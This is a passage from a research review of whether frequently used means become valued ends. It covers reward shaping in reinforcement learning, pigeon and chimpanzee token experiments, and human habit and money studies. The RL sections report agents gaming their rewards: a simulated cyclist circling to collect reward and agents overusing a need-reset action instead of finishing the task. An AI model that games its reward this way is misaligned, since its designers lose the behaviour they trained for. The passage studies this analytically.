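Here $F$ is the bonus, not fitness, and $\gamma$ is the usual discount. The potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the potential is 0 in the hall, 10 at the key and 20 at the door. The agent earns 9 for going from the hall to the key and 8 for going on to the door, and it loses 20 for returning to the hall. Discounting the later steps, the whole loop is worth

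$$9 + 0.9 \times 8 - 0.81 \times 20 = 0$$

so the agent gains nothing by going round in circles. Forbes and colleagues recall a simulated cyclist whose designers rewarded it for moving towards its goal. It rode in small circles and collected the reward over and over without ever arriving. Similarly, paying an agent for every step it spent next to the key could keep it there for good, like the agent in the halfway state described by Marklund and colleagues.

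Over an endless run, all the potentials cancel except the starting state's, which the agent can't change, so the bonuses don't affect which actions are best. If an episode ends, the final state's potential also remains. The designer has to set it to zero, or the agent might do better by ending the episode at the door than by completing the task.

Singh and colleagues cite a proof that these shaping bonuses have the same effect as starting the agent with different stored values. A shaping bonus therefore acts as a cached value that the agent can unlearn. In the world with the empty boxes, such a bonus would have helped only if its effect had lasted through the 10,000 steps without food. It wouldn't have helped the agent that got stuck looking for hidden worms, because it wouldn't have changed the best plan under that agent's faulty model.

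However, shaping can help an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. If the potential of each state equals its true value, the agent needs to look only one step ahead to choose well. A designer who knew those values could therefore make up for the agent's short foresight without giving it any new ends.

Forbes and colleagues extended the method to more complicated rewards, such as bonuses for curiosity, and proved that the best policies stay the same. In two simple test worlds, their versions kept agents from settling on worse behaviour and sometimes sped up learning. The proof assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's future actions, so it doesn't cover most rewards for "empowerment", which encourage an agent to keep many options open. This gap matters here because keeping options open is close to what Turner and colleagues mean by power.

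### Satisfied agents that don't solve the task

Even if the best policy solves the task, a limited agent may not learn it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents three needs: to see something new, to pick up an object and to open a door. The needs $h_k$ grow over time, and the agent earns a reward when they fall:

$$D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

This is a shaping bonus with potential $-D$, apart from discounting and the leftover amount at the end of an episode. Each need starts at 0.5, so $D$ starts at 0.75. Since $D$ can't fall below zero, the agent can earn at most 0.75 from relieving its needs in one episode.

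In the main task, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. All 20 agents with slowly growing needs learned to do this, compared with 11 of the 20 that received only the task reward. Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly, so the benefit seems to have come from rewarding each step once.

Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. Across four settings, 2 of 80 agents solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset. None of 20 agents solved a second task, compared with all 20 without the reset.

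The agents could have earned more reward by avoiding this failure. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first task and found that in each one an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and then reaching the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

The agents' behaviour was close to random, so it doesn't show that they had come to care more about relief than about the goal. They used the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, while an agent choosing at random would use it on 14%. Metoyer suspects that almost random behaviour already brought nearly all the available relief, which obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal, but he didn't test this explanation. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset was enough for all 20 agents in one setting to solve the task again, whereas only 3 of 20 solved it with a penalty of 0.01.

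Some agents without the reset got stuck on a means. When needs grew very fast, 9 of 10 agents in the first task ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. This relieved one need while the other two stayed high, and on average the agents lost about 0.94 per episode. In the second task, agents also picked up the key repeatedly at first, but almost all of them stopped. These results show that a cap on the reward doesn't always prevent such failures, but they come from one learning algorithm and two small tasks, so they don't show how common the failures are.

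### What the designers chose

Singh and colleagues compare their search to evolution, which acts on how many offspring animals leave. They argue that evolution made play and exploration rewarding because these helped animals reproduce in many environments. Children start exploring soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it leads to food. The simulations make this account more plausible, since a search that selected only for fitness produced agents with built-in rewards for relieving thirst, opening boxes and trying unfamiliar actions.

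But the researchers decided what the search could reward. In the world with boxes, the reward could depend on hunger and on whether the boxes were open, but not on the agent's location. In the world with worms, they included a bonus for unfamiliar actions because they expected exploration to help. The search only had to find the size of each reward. Zheng and colleagues restricted their network less, but they still built a separate network to produce rewards and chose tasks that would show what it could learn.

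The search also took a lot of computation, which the agents' scores don't reflect. This effort belongs in the formula for the amortization payoff as part of $K$, the one-time effort of learning a stored value. Evolution can spread such effort over many generations, but an agent that had to run the search itself might never benefit enough to make up for it. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that takes less computation and adjusts the reward during a single life, but it too changes a reward function that the designer has set up for this purpose.

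Reinforcement learning usually keeps the reward fixed and changes only the agent. To make the agent value a means in the same way, training would have to build something inside the agent that works like a reward. None of these simulations tested whether training does this.

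## Animal experiments on tokens paired with many rewards

Animals can learn to work for things that meant nothing to them at first. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* recounts how B. F. Skinner paired a clicking sound with food, after which animals pressed a lever for the click even when no food arrived. Psychologists call anything that strengthens the behaviour it follows a reinforcer. Food is a primary reinforcer because a hungry animal wants it without training, while the click is a conditioned reinforcer because it gets its effect from being paired with food. Conditioned reinforcers are probably the closest thing in animal psychology to a means with a stored value.

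A generalized conditioned reinforcer is a signal or token that becomes rewarding after being paired with many different rewards. Money is the usual example. Skinner claimed in 1953 that such reinforcers should be stronger and more durable than those paired with a single reward. According to DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014) in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, he reasoned that an animal is more likely to lack at least one of many rewards than to lack any particular one.

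Suppose a token buys $n$ rewards, the animal lacks reward $i$ with probability $p_i$, and these needs are independent. If $a$ is the probability that the animal can still exchange the token, then

$$\Pr(\text{token is useful now}) = a\left[1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\right]$$

If each $p_i$ is 0.3 and exchange always works, a token that buys one reward is useful 30% of the time, one that buys two is useful 51% of the time, and one that buys ten, 97%. But if exchange stops, $a$ is zero and all three tokens are useless.

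"Durable" can therefore mean that a token still motivates an animal sated on one reward, or that it still motivates an animal after the token can no longer be exchanged for any reward. Skinner's reason supports only the first kind of durability. The caching argument also depends on the second, because its sixth step is that a stored value can persist after the reason for it is gone.

### Chimpanzees with poker chips

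In the 1930s, Wolfe and Cowles found that chimpanzees would work for tokens they associated with food. DeFulio and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wolfe had three chimpanzees choose between yellow poker chips, which bought water, and black ones, which bought peanuts. The chimpanzees went 16 hours without food or without water before a test, and Wolfe switched which one they lacked every two days. All three generally preferred the chip that bought what they were missing. The effect was stronger in other chimpanzees that had gone 24 hours without one reward and had just had their fill of the other.

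If a chimpanzee had stored a single value for each chip, averaged over hungry and thirsty days, its preference would not have switched so readily. It must have taken its current need into account, either by recalling what each chip could be exchanged for or by storing one value for hungry days and another for thirsty days. An experimenter could distinguish these two explanations by looking at an animal's first choice the first time it is thirsty.

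Wolfe had no chip that could be exchanged for both peanuts and water, so he could not test Skinner's later claim. DeFulio and colleagues write that none of the dozens of laboratory token studies after Wolfe's had tested it in animals either. Two experiments from 1966 used brief signals instead of tokens and found only weak effects that soon faded.

### Pigeons with three kinds of token

DeFulio and colleagues worked in the laboratory of Timothy Hackenberg, who has studied token systems for decades. Their six pigeons earned small coloured lights as tokens. Green tokens bought food at one end of the chamber, red tokens bought water at the other, and white tokens bought either. A bird pecked one key to earn tokens and another to start an exchange period, when it could spend them.

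In one test of white tokens, the birds were short of water but had free food in their home cages. Sessions alternated between the two ends of the chamber. At the food end, the birds earned about two white tokens for every green one and usually carried them across to buy water. Thirsty birds would be expected to prefer white tokens, since green ones bought only food.

The choice at the water end is more informative because red and white tokens both cost one peck and both bought water. A white token's only advantage was that it could also buy food, which the birds could eat freely at home. The birds still earned an average of 3.65 white tokens for every red one, but this ratio ranged from 0.35 in one bird to about 10 in another. The white key was also always on the right, so some birds may have preferred that side. In a separate experiment with the same birds, DeFulio and colleagues found no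 consistent preference when all the tokens cost one peck.

In *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons*, Andrade and Hackenberg (2017) later offered four of these pigeons all the choices at once. When prices were equal, three mostly earned white tokens and the fourth mostly earned tokens for a single reward. Because these were the same birds, the results show that their preferences were stable but add little evidence about other pigeons.

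### What happened when prices rose

A more demanding test of a reinforcer is how much work an animal will do for it. In the second experiment by DeFulio and colleagues, hungry birds stopped earning green and red tokens when the number of pecks required rose from one to 25. When the requirement rose only for white tokens, it sometimes had to reach up to 100 pecks before earnings fell by a similar amount.

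The layout of the sessions explains at least part of what looks like a stronger attachment to white tokens. A hungry bird could always earn cheap white tokens when green ones became expensive, but when white tokens became expensive, it could earn cheap green ones only at the food end. At the water end, expensive white tokens were the only kind that bought food.

Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, measured demand more thoroughly, in six new pigeons and with prices that could rise as high as 1,500 pecks. They fitted each bird's behaviour with the equation

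$$\log Q = \log Q_0 + k\left(e^{-\alpha Q_0 C} - 1\right)$$

where $Q$ is the number of rewards the bird earns at price $C$, $Q_0$ is the number it earns when the price is lowest, $k$ sets the range of the curve, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly demand falls. From the fitted curve they could find the price at which a bird does the most work. Suppose a price rise from 10 pecks to 20 cuts a bird's rewards from 100 to 70. Its total work rises from 1,000 pecks to 1,400. If a further rise to 40 cuts its rewards to 20, its work falls to 800. The higher the price at which work peaks, the more the bird tolerates high prices.

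The table gives averages for the six birds. The first row uses a standardized price scale. The last row comes from a separate test in which the price rose after every reward until the bird stopped.

| Measure | Food tokens | Tokens for either | Water tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price at which work peaks | 331 | 215 | 99 |
| Rewards earned at the lowest price | 721 | 1,009 | 91 |
| Last price paid before stopping, in pecks | 280 | 207 | 214 |

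White tokens came first only in the second row, where the sessions supplied all the birds' food and water, so there was more to exchange tokens for. If pairing with more rewards always made a token more powerful, white tokens should have come first in every row. The differences in the last row were too inconsistent between birds to mean much. When the birds chose between two kinds of token, they preferred food tokens to white ones and white ones to water tokens.

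Tan and Hackenberg point out that white tokens were at a slight disadvantage, because spending one took an extra peck. They also suggest that demand for white tokens is a mixture of demand for food and demand for water, which would put it between the two. The birds' choices support this, since birds that could earn food tokens mostly spent their white tokens on water, and birds that could earn water tokens mostly spent theirs on food.

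White tokens were most useful when the number of pecks needed to earn tokens changed unexpectedly. Andrade and Hackenberg raised this number for all tokens at one end of the chamber, usually from five to 50. The birds then earned more white tokens at the other end and spent most of them on the reward that had become harder to earn. As a result, the total number of tokens they earned and spent fell by only 18%. Because white tokens could be exchanged for several rewards, they saved the birds a great deal of work, as the third step of the caching argument would predict.

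### Free food and free water

In DeFulio and colleagues' experiments, the birds kept earning white tokens whether they were short of water or food, so having plenty of one reward did not stop them from working for the tokens. They spent the tokens mainly on water when water was restricted, and almost entirely on food when food was restricted. But each shortage lasted many sessions, and DeFulio and colleagues concede that white tokens may have worked much like water tokens in one period and food tokens in the other.

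Similar evidence comes from children. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities* describes an experiment in which eating snacks beforehand disrupted children's work for snacks but left their work for tokens fairly stable.

Andrade and Hackenberg tried a harsher test by giving their pigeons free food and water outside the sessions. The average number of tokens the birds earned per session fell from 236 to 44. In the formula above, every $p_i$ had fallen at once, so pairing the tokens with several rewards could no longer keep up their value. The birds still exchanged the tokens they earned, nearly always for food, so the remaining 44 don't show that they wanted tokens for their own sake.

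Lubinski and Thompson reported in 1987 that pigeons kept performing a task for a flashing light they had learned to associate with food and water, even when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. However, Andrade and Hackenberg note that these tests were single sessions of five trials. A bird might easily keep going that long before its behaviour adjusted.

### When tokens stop buying anything

To test the other kind of durability, Andrade and Hackenberg used extinction: the birds could still earn tokens, but pecking the exchange key now only turned off a token light and sounded a beep. Within a few sessions, token earning fell to low levels in all four birds, whether they normally got all their food and water from tokens or had free food and water at home.

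These birds had worked for tokens in hundreds of daily sessions, and most of them preferred the type that could be exchanged for two kinds of reward. If long use and several rewards were enough to make an animal value tokens for their own sake, these birds would probably have done so. But the experiment used only four pigeons, and money buys far more than two kinds of reward. Andrade and Hackenberg also did not compare how quickly the birds stopped working for each type of token, so a wider range of rewards might slow extinction a little without preventing it.

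A signal can lose its value quickly, even without a long extinction test. In a 1987 pigeon experiment summarised in Behaviorist Book Club's *Devaluation of stimuli contingent on choice*, a coloured key soon lost its reinforcing effect once the birds had learned that it no longer led to food. According to Thrailkill (2013), in *Token reinforcement and resistance to change*, people's behaviour also often reverts when a token programme ends.

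The speed of extinction also depends on how reliable the token was beforehand. If a token has always bought food, one failed exchange is a strong sign that something has changed. If it bought food only half the time, the animal would need five failures in a row to see a run that was unlikely under the old odds (about a 3% chance). If it bought food one time in ten, the animal would need 29 failures in a row (about a 5% chance).

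An animal could therefore persist for a long time because it is still learning that the token is worthless, even if it doesn't want the token for its own sake. The birds in Andrade and Hackenberg's experiment had always been able to exchange their tokens for something, which probably helped them adjust quickly. They might well have taken longer if the tokens had been unreliable.

Animal trainers use this when they sometimes click without giving food. *Function matters*, a review of research on clicker training, considers intermittent pairing with food likely to make a click most effective, but warns that the click may weaken if food doesn't follow at least some of the time. The finding isn't settled, and the review calls for experiments on how best to thin out the food. In early laboratory studies, researchers often tested conditioned reinforcers after they had stopped giving food, and the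 effects were weak and short-lived. The effects were much stronger when researchers kept pairing the signal with food.

### Valued in themselves or read as signals

Behaviour analysts disagree about why animals work for tokens. On the traditional view, pairing a token with rewards gives it some value of its own, which strengthens whatever behaviour produced the token. Timothy Shahan and others have suggested instead that a token is more like a signpost. The animal uses it to learn where food is or what to do next, and follows it to get the food.

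When Andrade and Hackenberg removed the token lights and left everything else in place, the birds kept working at 78% of their previous rate, so the tokens seem to have added little. But an exchange required only one peck in that experiment, and the birds could still see the lights that marked the exchange period.

The token lights mattered more in the experiments by DeFulio and colleagues, where an exchange could require 50 or 100 pecks. When an exchange takes that many pecks, birds do better to save several tokens first, and they saved many fewer when the lights were off. The lights may have helped by showing how many tokens a bird had saved, which would fit the signpost view. But the birds might also have saved more because they found each new light rewarding.

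Thrailkill describes another test, based on the idea that strongly reinforced behaviour should better withstand disruption. Suppose a pigeon pecks 60 times a minute under a red light and 20 times under a green one, and feeding it beforehand lowers these rates to 45 and 10. It has kept 75% of its pecking under red and 50% under green, so pecking under red is more resistant. More frequent food reliably increases this resistance. In experiments by Shahan and Christopher Podlesnik, pigeons could peck a key to find out whether food was currently available. More frequent signals made them peck that key more often, but did not make the pecking more resistant. This counts against the view that signals strengthen behaviour as food does.

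Thrailkill then tried the same test with tokens. His pigeons earned tokens at different rates under different coloured lights and exchanged the tokens for food. He fed the birds before some sessions. The token rate had a small but consistent effect on resistance, which he took as weak support for the traditional view. But it had an inconsistent effect on how fast the birds normally pecked, so the full pattern did not match the predictions of either view.

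Tokens may act as both reinforcers and cues. Tan and Hackenberg summarise a 2015 experiment in which Christopher Bullock and Hackenberg found that tokens acted as reinforcers when pigeons had to peck to get them. When the tokens appeared without any pecking and signalled that pecking would be rewarded, they acted as cues.

Parrots provide a little evidence that an animal can like a token for itself. In *Economic Decision-Making in Parrots*, birds chose between a piece of food and a token they could exchange for food of low, medium or high value. When the two were worth the same, about half the African grey parrots and some of the blue-headed macaws took the token, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. Taking the token was usually the better choice in the main tests, so these birds may have learned a simple rule of taking the token. Even if the birds did value the tokens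 themselves, all but one took the food when it was worth more than the token.

Pigeons, however, do seem to give up some food for information. *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors* notes that they sometimes favour an option with more informative signals even when it brings food less often. So an animal that treats a token as a signal may still value it. This is relevant to information as a convergent subgoal, but these experiments don't show whether pairing a signal with many rewards makes it more attractive.

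The dispute matters for the caching argument because the two views imply that animals store different things. If a token has value of its own, the animal has stored something like "tokens are good" and can act on it without recalling what tokens buy. This saves planning, but the animal may also want tokens it cannot use. If a token is a signpost, the animal has stored links such as "white tokens lead to food" and "white tokens lead to water", and has to compare them with what it currently needs. More rewards then mean more links, with no single large value that could outlast them all. The two views overlap, since a cached value in reinforcement learning is also a prediction of reward, but they differ on whether the animal's prediction still includes *which* reward is coming.

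Wolfe's chimpanzees and the pigeons' spending both suggest that animals keep track of which reward a token buys, at least when their needs change often. This helps explain why tokens with several uses stay effective when an animal is sated on one reward. The experiments support that kind of durability, but they give no good reason to think the tokens stay effective once they can no longer be exchanged. Nor do they prove that broad usefulness never entrenches a means, because hardly anyone has looked. *Token Reinforcement* (2023), from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, calls the subject strangely under-explored. Newer work such as *Behavioral economic analysis of pigeons' token accumulation and reinforcer demand* again uses tokens that buy only food.

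A direct test would train one group of animals with a token they can exchange for only one reward and another group with a token they can exchange for any of ten, keeping the number of exchanges and their reliability the same. The experimenter would then end all exchange and count how many tokens each group kept earning. To check that the animals had stored more than a habit of pecking one key, the experimenter could also make a different key deliver the tokens and see whether the animals learned to peck it. Studies of people pursuing money and points could examine tokens with far more uses, and the experimenter could simply tell the subjects that the tokens are now worthless.

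## Experiments and diaries on human habits, goals and means

A man who buys coffee at the same kiosk every morning soon does so with little thought. He also pays for train tickets, haircuts, presents and a plumber, each in a different place and for a different reason. Money is useful to him far more often than the kiosk is, so on the simplest version of the caching argument, money should be the more entrenched subgoal. But psychologists who study habits would expect the kiosk trip to become the stronger habit, because they think repetition builds habits mainly when the setting stays the same.

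If they are right, a means that people use in constantly changing settings should produce only weak habits, however often it helps. This is probably the best evidence from humans against the idea that frequent use alone entrenches a means.

### Diaries of everyday habits

In *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002), students wore wristwatches that chimed every hour, and at each chime they wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. In the first study, 70 students kept this diary for a day and listed one activity at a time. In the second, 209 students kept it for two days and could list several. The researchers counted an activity as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of the activities in the first study and 43% in the second.

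Students often thought about something else during a habit. Their thoughts matched what they were doing 40% of the time during habits and 70% during other activities in the first study, and 44% and 60% in the second. Students also rated habits as needing less attention and less thought beforehand, and they felt less stressed during them. This supports the second step of the caching argument, that storing something saves thinking, although the saving was only partial.

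A later diary study of people outside the university put the share of habitual activities at 47%. *Habits Across the Lifespan* (Quinn, 2005) found no overall relation between people's age and how much of their behaviour was habitual.

These diaries can't show whether habits weaken when the setting changes, because the researchers classed even daily reading as nonhabitual if the student always read somewhere different. To test that, researchers would have to measure a habit before the setting changes and again afterward.

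### Students who changed university

Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, did this with 115 students who were transferring to a new university. About a month before the new semester and again a month into it, the students answered questions about exercising, watching television and reading the newspaper. The researchers scored the strength of each old habit as

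$$H = F \times S$$

where $F$ is how often the student did the activity and $S$ is how stable the setting was, each on a scale from 0 to 3. A student who exercised almost every day in the same gym scored 9. One who went to the same gym once a week scored 6, and one who exercised almost every day but rarely in the same place scored only 3.

Students tended to keep strong habits after the move only when the relevant part of the setting stayed the same. For example, those with strong exercise habits kept them up if they exercised in the same kind of place as before, such as at home or in a gym. Those who usually read the newspaper with other people kept reading it if they still had company.

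When the setting changed, behaviour sometimes began to depend on students' intentions. Among those with strong exercise habits who noticed a big change, each extra point of intention on a nine-point scale was associated with 0.51 more exercise on a standardized scale. Among those who noticed little change, the figure was −0.16, so students who intended to exercise more did not exercise more.

Wood and colleagues also repeated their analyses using frequency alone to measure habit. The main result then appeared in only one case, newspaper reading when the student's company changed. Frequency alone was therefore a poorer guide than frequency combined with the stability of the setting. This counts against any version of the caching argument based only on the number of uses.

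The evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The predicted pattern appeared in seven of twelve analyses, in one of them only marginally. It had two chances to appear in each analysis, so luck alone should have produced about one significant result. However, the researchers had also tried other features of the setting, such as what students did just beforehand, which made no difference. They couldn't assign students to new settings at random, and students with strong exercise habits were more likely to find similar places to exercise, perhaps because they wanted to keep the habit.

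### Stale popcorn

In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) controlled the setting. They gave each person a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. In a campus cinema, 98 people ate it while watching 15 minutes of film trailers. Another 60 ate it in a meeting room while watching music videos. Afterwards the researchers weighed the boxes and asked each person how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

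The table shows how much more of the box people ate when the popcorn was fresh, in percentage points. The rows are estimates for people with below-average, average and above-average popcorn habits.

| Habit of eating popcorn at the cinema | In the cinema | In the meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 |

People with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. In the cinema they still ate about 63% of the box, and the 10-point difference between fresh and stale popcorn was not statistically significant. In the meeting room they ate much less of the stale popcorn.

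In a second experiment, 89 people ate popcorn in the cinema from boxes with a handle that kept one hand occupied. When people with strong habits had to eat with the hand they didn't normally use, they ate about 13 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, although this result was marginal. With their usual hand, they ate slightly more of the stale popcorn, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

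If these people had stored a high value for popcorn, that value should have carried over to the meeting room, where the popcorn and the boxes were the same. They seem instead to have stored an action that the cinema triggered and that they could perform smoothly only with their usual hand.

The statistics support this account only weakly. The key interactions had p-values of 0.043 and 0.029, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and these rose to 0.07 and 0.13 when Neal and colleagues adjusted for how much people liked the popcorn. They found no difference among people with strong habits, but their data don't rule one out. The 95% interval for the cinema estimate runs from eating about 23 points less of the stale popcorn to eating 4 points more. Because people reported their habits after eating, a large helping may also have influenced their answers.

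Researchers have also had trouble creating such habits in the laboratory. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people insensitive to outcomes.

### Whether habits contain goals

Another experiment, described by Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013), suggests that habits are linked more closely to places than to purposes. Researchers showed habitual runners words for the places where they ran, too quickly for the runners to notice. These words brought running to mind, but words for the runners' own reasons for running, such as weight or health, did not.

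Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argued in 2020 that goals drive habitual behaviour too. Wood and colleagues replied in 2021 with a new analysis of action slips, the mistakes people make when an old response intrudes. They concluded that a familiar setting activates the habitual response whatever the person's goal, but that someone can carry out the response while pursuing a goal. For example, the man at the kiosk may well want coffee, even if he would have stopped there without wanting any.

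Settings that differ in most ways can also share the features that trigger a habit. *Habits in Dual Process Models* gives the example of someone who adds sugar to a coffee cup at home and may do the same with other cups because they share these features. Card readers look much alike in bakeries and garages, so a person could acquire a habit of tapping a card in both. But that habit would still be a stored action, and it would not prompt anyone to go and earn more money.

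### Points and ice cream

Goals and valuations carry over to new settings better than habits do. In their study of students who moved, Wood and colleagues note that a goal can become active automatically and still allow many ways of reaching it. It can also stay active, or even grow stronger, until the person reaches it. Someone who arrives in a new city wanting money can look for work there, even though all the cues for the old job are gone. The evidence on habits therefore leaves open whether people store the *value* of an all-purpose means.

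*Medium Maximization* (Hsee and colleagues, 2003) studied one such means, the "medium", which is a token like money or points that people receive for their effort and can exchange for something they want. In one experiment, described in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students could work six minutes for vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task. Other students could earn 60 points for six minutes or 100 points for seven, then exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 points for pistachio. More than half of these students chose the longer task.

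The points changed nothing about the work or the ice cream. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, because 100 looks better than 60 even when what it buys is no better. They also describe illusions in which points seem certain when the final reward isn't, or hide diminishing returns. If each hour of work brings ten more points but each extra ten points buys less than the last, a worker who watches only the points may work too long. Spiller and Ariely (2020) likewise describe how people can focus on a medium itself, beyond its effect on what they consume.

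The students had never used these points before, so a misleading stored value is only one possible explanation for their choice. They may have applied a rule from exams, wages and loyalty cards that more points are usually better. A value learned from many kinds of points would then have carried over to a new one, much as the caching argument would suggest. Or they may have taken the higher number as a sign that the pistachio was worth more, which would be a mistake about the ice cream and wouldn't involve a stored value for points.

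Either way, the students all exchanged their points for ice cream at the end. The experiment shows that a means can distort people's choices even when they want it only for what they can exchange it for.

### Earning too many chocolates

Ten years later, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Overearning*, studied whether people work for more than they can use. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button that interrupted it with a noise like sawing wood. Some earned a chocolate for every 20 presses and others for every 120. In a second phase they could eat the chocolates they had earned, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any home.

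The people who earned a chocolate for every 20 presses earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3. They pressed the button about 214 times, when 86 presses would have earned the chocolates they ate. The others pressed about 300 times and earned 2.5 chocolates. Hsee and colleagues attribute the waste to "mindless accumulation", a tendency for people to work until they are tired instead of until they have enough.

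In a second experiment, people earned jokes and had to read them all within three minutes. The ideal number was about 6.6, but people earned 11.3. When people were first asked how many jokes they wanted, they earned 6.9 and were happier afterwards.

The question's effect is a strong reason not to treat overearning as terminalization. A person who wanted jokes for their own sake, apart from the pleasure of reading them, would have had no reason to stop at seven. These people seem to have followed a rule of earning while they could, without checking whether it served its purpose. The rule makes sense in ordinary life, where people can usually save what they earn.

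The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* describes another version, in which the researchers stopped some people from earning more than 12 chocolates. These people could still press for the noise, but they listened to it less than people without a limit and were happier. Evidently, people weren't doing the work for enjoyment.

The chocolates also had only one use, so the experiments can't show whether having many uses makes overearning worse. The consultancy Aubrey Daniels International complained in *Overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers* that the studies were too narrow to support conclusions about working life. Hsee told Chicago Booth Review that the team wasn't claiming its results applied directly to real life, only that they might.

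### Money as a tool or a drug

Money has far more uses than points or chocolates. In 2006, the psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley asked why people want it so strongly when it has no biological use. They compared a tool theory, in which people want money only for what they can get with it, with a drug theory, in which money acts on the mind somewhat like a drug. Under the drug theory, money triggers a motive that evolved to secure some other benefit, but doesn't provide that benefit. Lea and Webley suggested that money exploits instincts for trading and for playing with objects.

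Lea and Webley concluded that the tool theory can't explain everything people do with money, so the drug theory is needed too. If they are right, some people do value money beyond its uses, as Mill thought. But under the drug theory, unlike in Mill's account, money attracts people because it resembles something they instinctively want, and its many uses matter much less.

This makes the miser a poor test of the caching argument. A miser could have cached the value of money over thousands of purchases, or could be responding to an instinct that doesn't depend on how many there were. Electricity is another all-purpose means. It helps with nearly everything people do at home, but hardly anyone seems to want it for its own sake. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because electricity is nearly always available, so most people rarely have to choose between getting more of it and doing something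 else. A better comparison would be a means that people have to work for and that doesn't resemble money.

People can also care too little about a means. UCLA Anderson Review's *Free Shipping* reports six experiments by Franklin Shaddy and Ayelet Fishbach in which people spent less time and money on something when they saw it as a step towards a further goal. A runner who thinks of a diet only as preparation for a faster race may spend less time and money on the diet. Terminalization would make people care too much about a means, and these results suggest that it is far from automatic, at least while people have the further goal in mind.

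### Why more uses could weaken the attachment

Two findings from the psychology of goals suggest that money's links to many desires may weaken one another, rather than add up to a strong desire for money itself, as Mill thought.

Ying Zhang, Ayelet Fishbach and Arie Kruglanski described the dilution effect in 2007. When people learn that a means serves more goals, they tend to think it serves each one less well. For example, people consider exercise less useful for losing weight if they hear that it also slows ageing. This can be a sensible guess, since a sofa bed is often less comfortable than an ordinary sofa or bed. But it is a mistake with money, which is no less useful for buying bread because it can also buy shoes.

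Dilution doesn't always make people avoid all-purpose means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single-purpose means has a link of strength 1 to its goal, and a means with ten uses has a link of strength 0.3 to each of its ten goals. The single-purpose means comes to mind more strongly when only one goal matters, but when four of the ten goals matter at once, the all-purpose means has the advantage because its links add up to 1.2. Real links may not add up so neatly. In *The multifinality constraints effect*, Köpetz, Faber and colleagues (2011) argue from five experiments that people who have several goals in mind narrow their choice to means that serve all of them.

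Dilution can also occur when several means serve the same goal. *Diluting Identity* treats social groups as means to people's goals, and in two of its studies, thinking of several groups that served the same goal weakened people's identification with any one of them. By analogy, a means with many substitutes should inspire less attachment. Money has substitutes for many purposes, since a person can borrow a ladder or cook dinner at home, but staying alive has hardly any. Convergent subgoals may therefore differ in how diluted they become, even if all of them serve many goals.

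Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that an activity feels like an end in itself when a person experiences the activity and its goal as one thing. They list four causes of this means–ends fusion: the person has often paired the activity with the goal, the link between them is unique, the two are similar, and the person reaches the goal soon after the activity. Woolley and Fishbach (2023), in *The Means–Ends Fusion Model of Intrinsic Motivation*, put the unique link first.

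Dancing for fun meets all four conditions, but saving money meets the first at most, because it serves many goals, resembles few of them and may pay off only years later. *The structure of intrinsic motivation* notes that people don't typically associate the pursuit of wealth with intrinsic motivation, but describes an employee so absorbed in working for a bonus that the work probably feels like an end in itself. The employee has one activity and one reward close at hand, which suggests that fusion happens in particular episodes of earning. It is harder to see how fusion would attach to money in general.

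Both findings may therefore predict less terminalization for all-purpose means. If a means becomes an end by taking on value from a goal, it should take on the most value where the link is strongest, and means that serve few goals tend to have stronger links to them. In the caching argument, repetition is the main cause of terminalization. Kruglanski and colleagues agree that repetition matters, but if two means are used equally often, one that serves ten goals is paired with each goal, on average, only a tenth as often as one that serves a single goal.

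However, neither finding settles the matter, because neither comes from a direct measurement of stored value. Dilution concerns how useful people think a means is for a particular goal. A person could link money only weakly to each of many purposes and still have a strong general sense that money is good. Weak links might even make that general value harder to correct. Someone who wants a boat ticket only to visit her sister will lose interest when the sister moves away, but someone who wants money without a specific reason readily in mind has no such reason whose loss would prompt her to reconsider.

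Fusion concerns how an activity feels while it still serves its goal. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* describes intrinsic motivation as a state in which people can't separate the benefits of a goal from its pursuit. An activity fused with its goal in this way may lose its appeal as soon as the goal disappears, but terminalization requires some of that appeal to remain.

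### An experiment that could decide

Most of this evidence makes sense if people store both actions and values. A change of setting weakens stored actions, as the students' move suggests, but it need not weaken stored values. It is less clear whether a means with many uses has a stronger stored value, as Mill thought, or a weaker one, as dilution and fusion suggest. None of the experiments so far varied the number of uses and then made the means useless.

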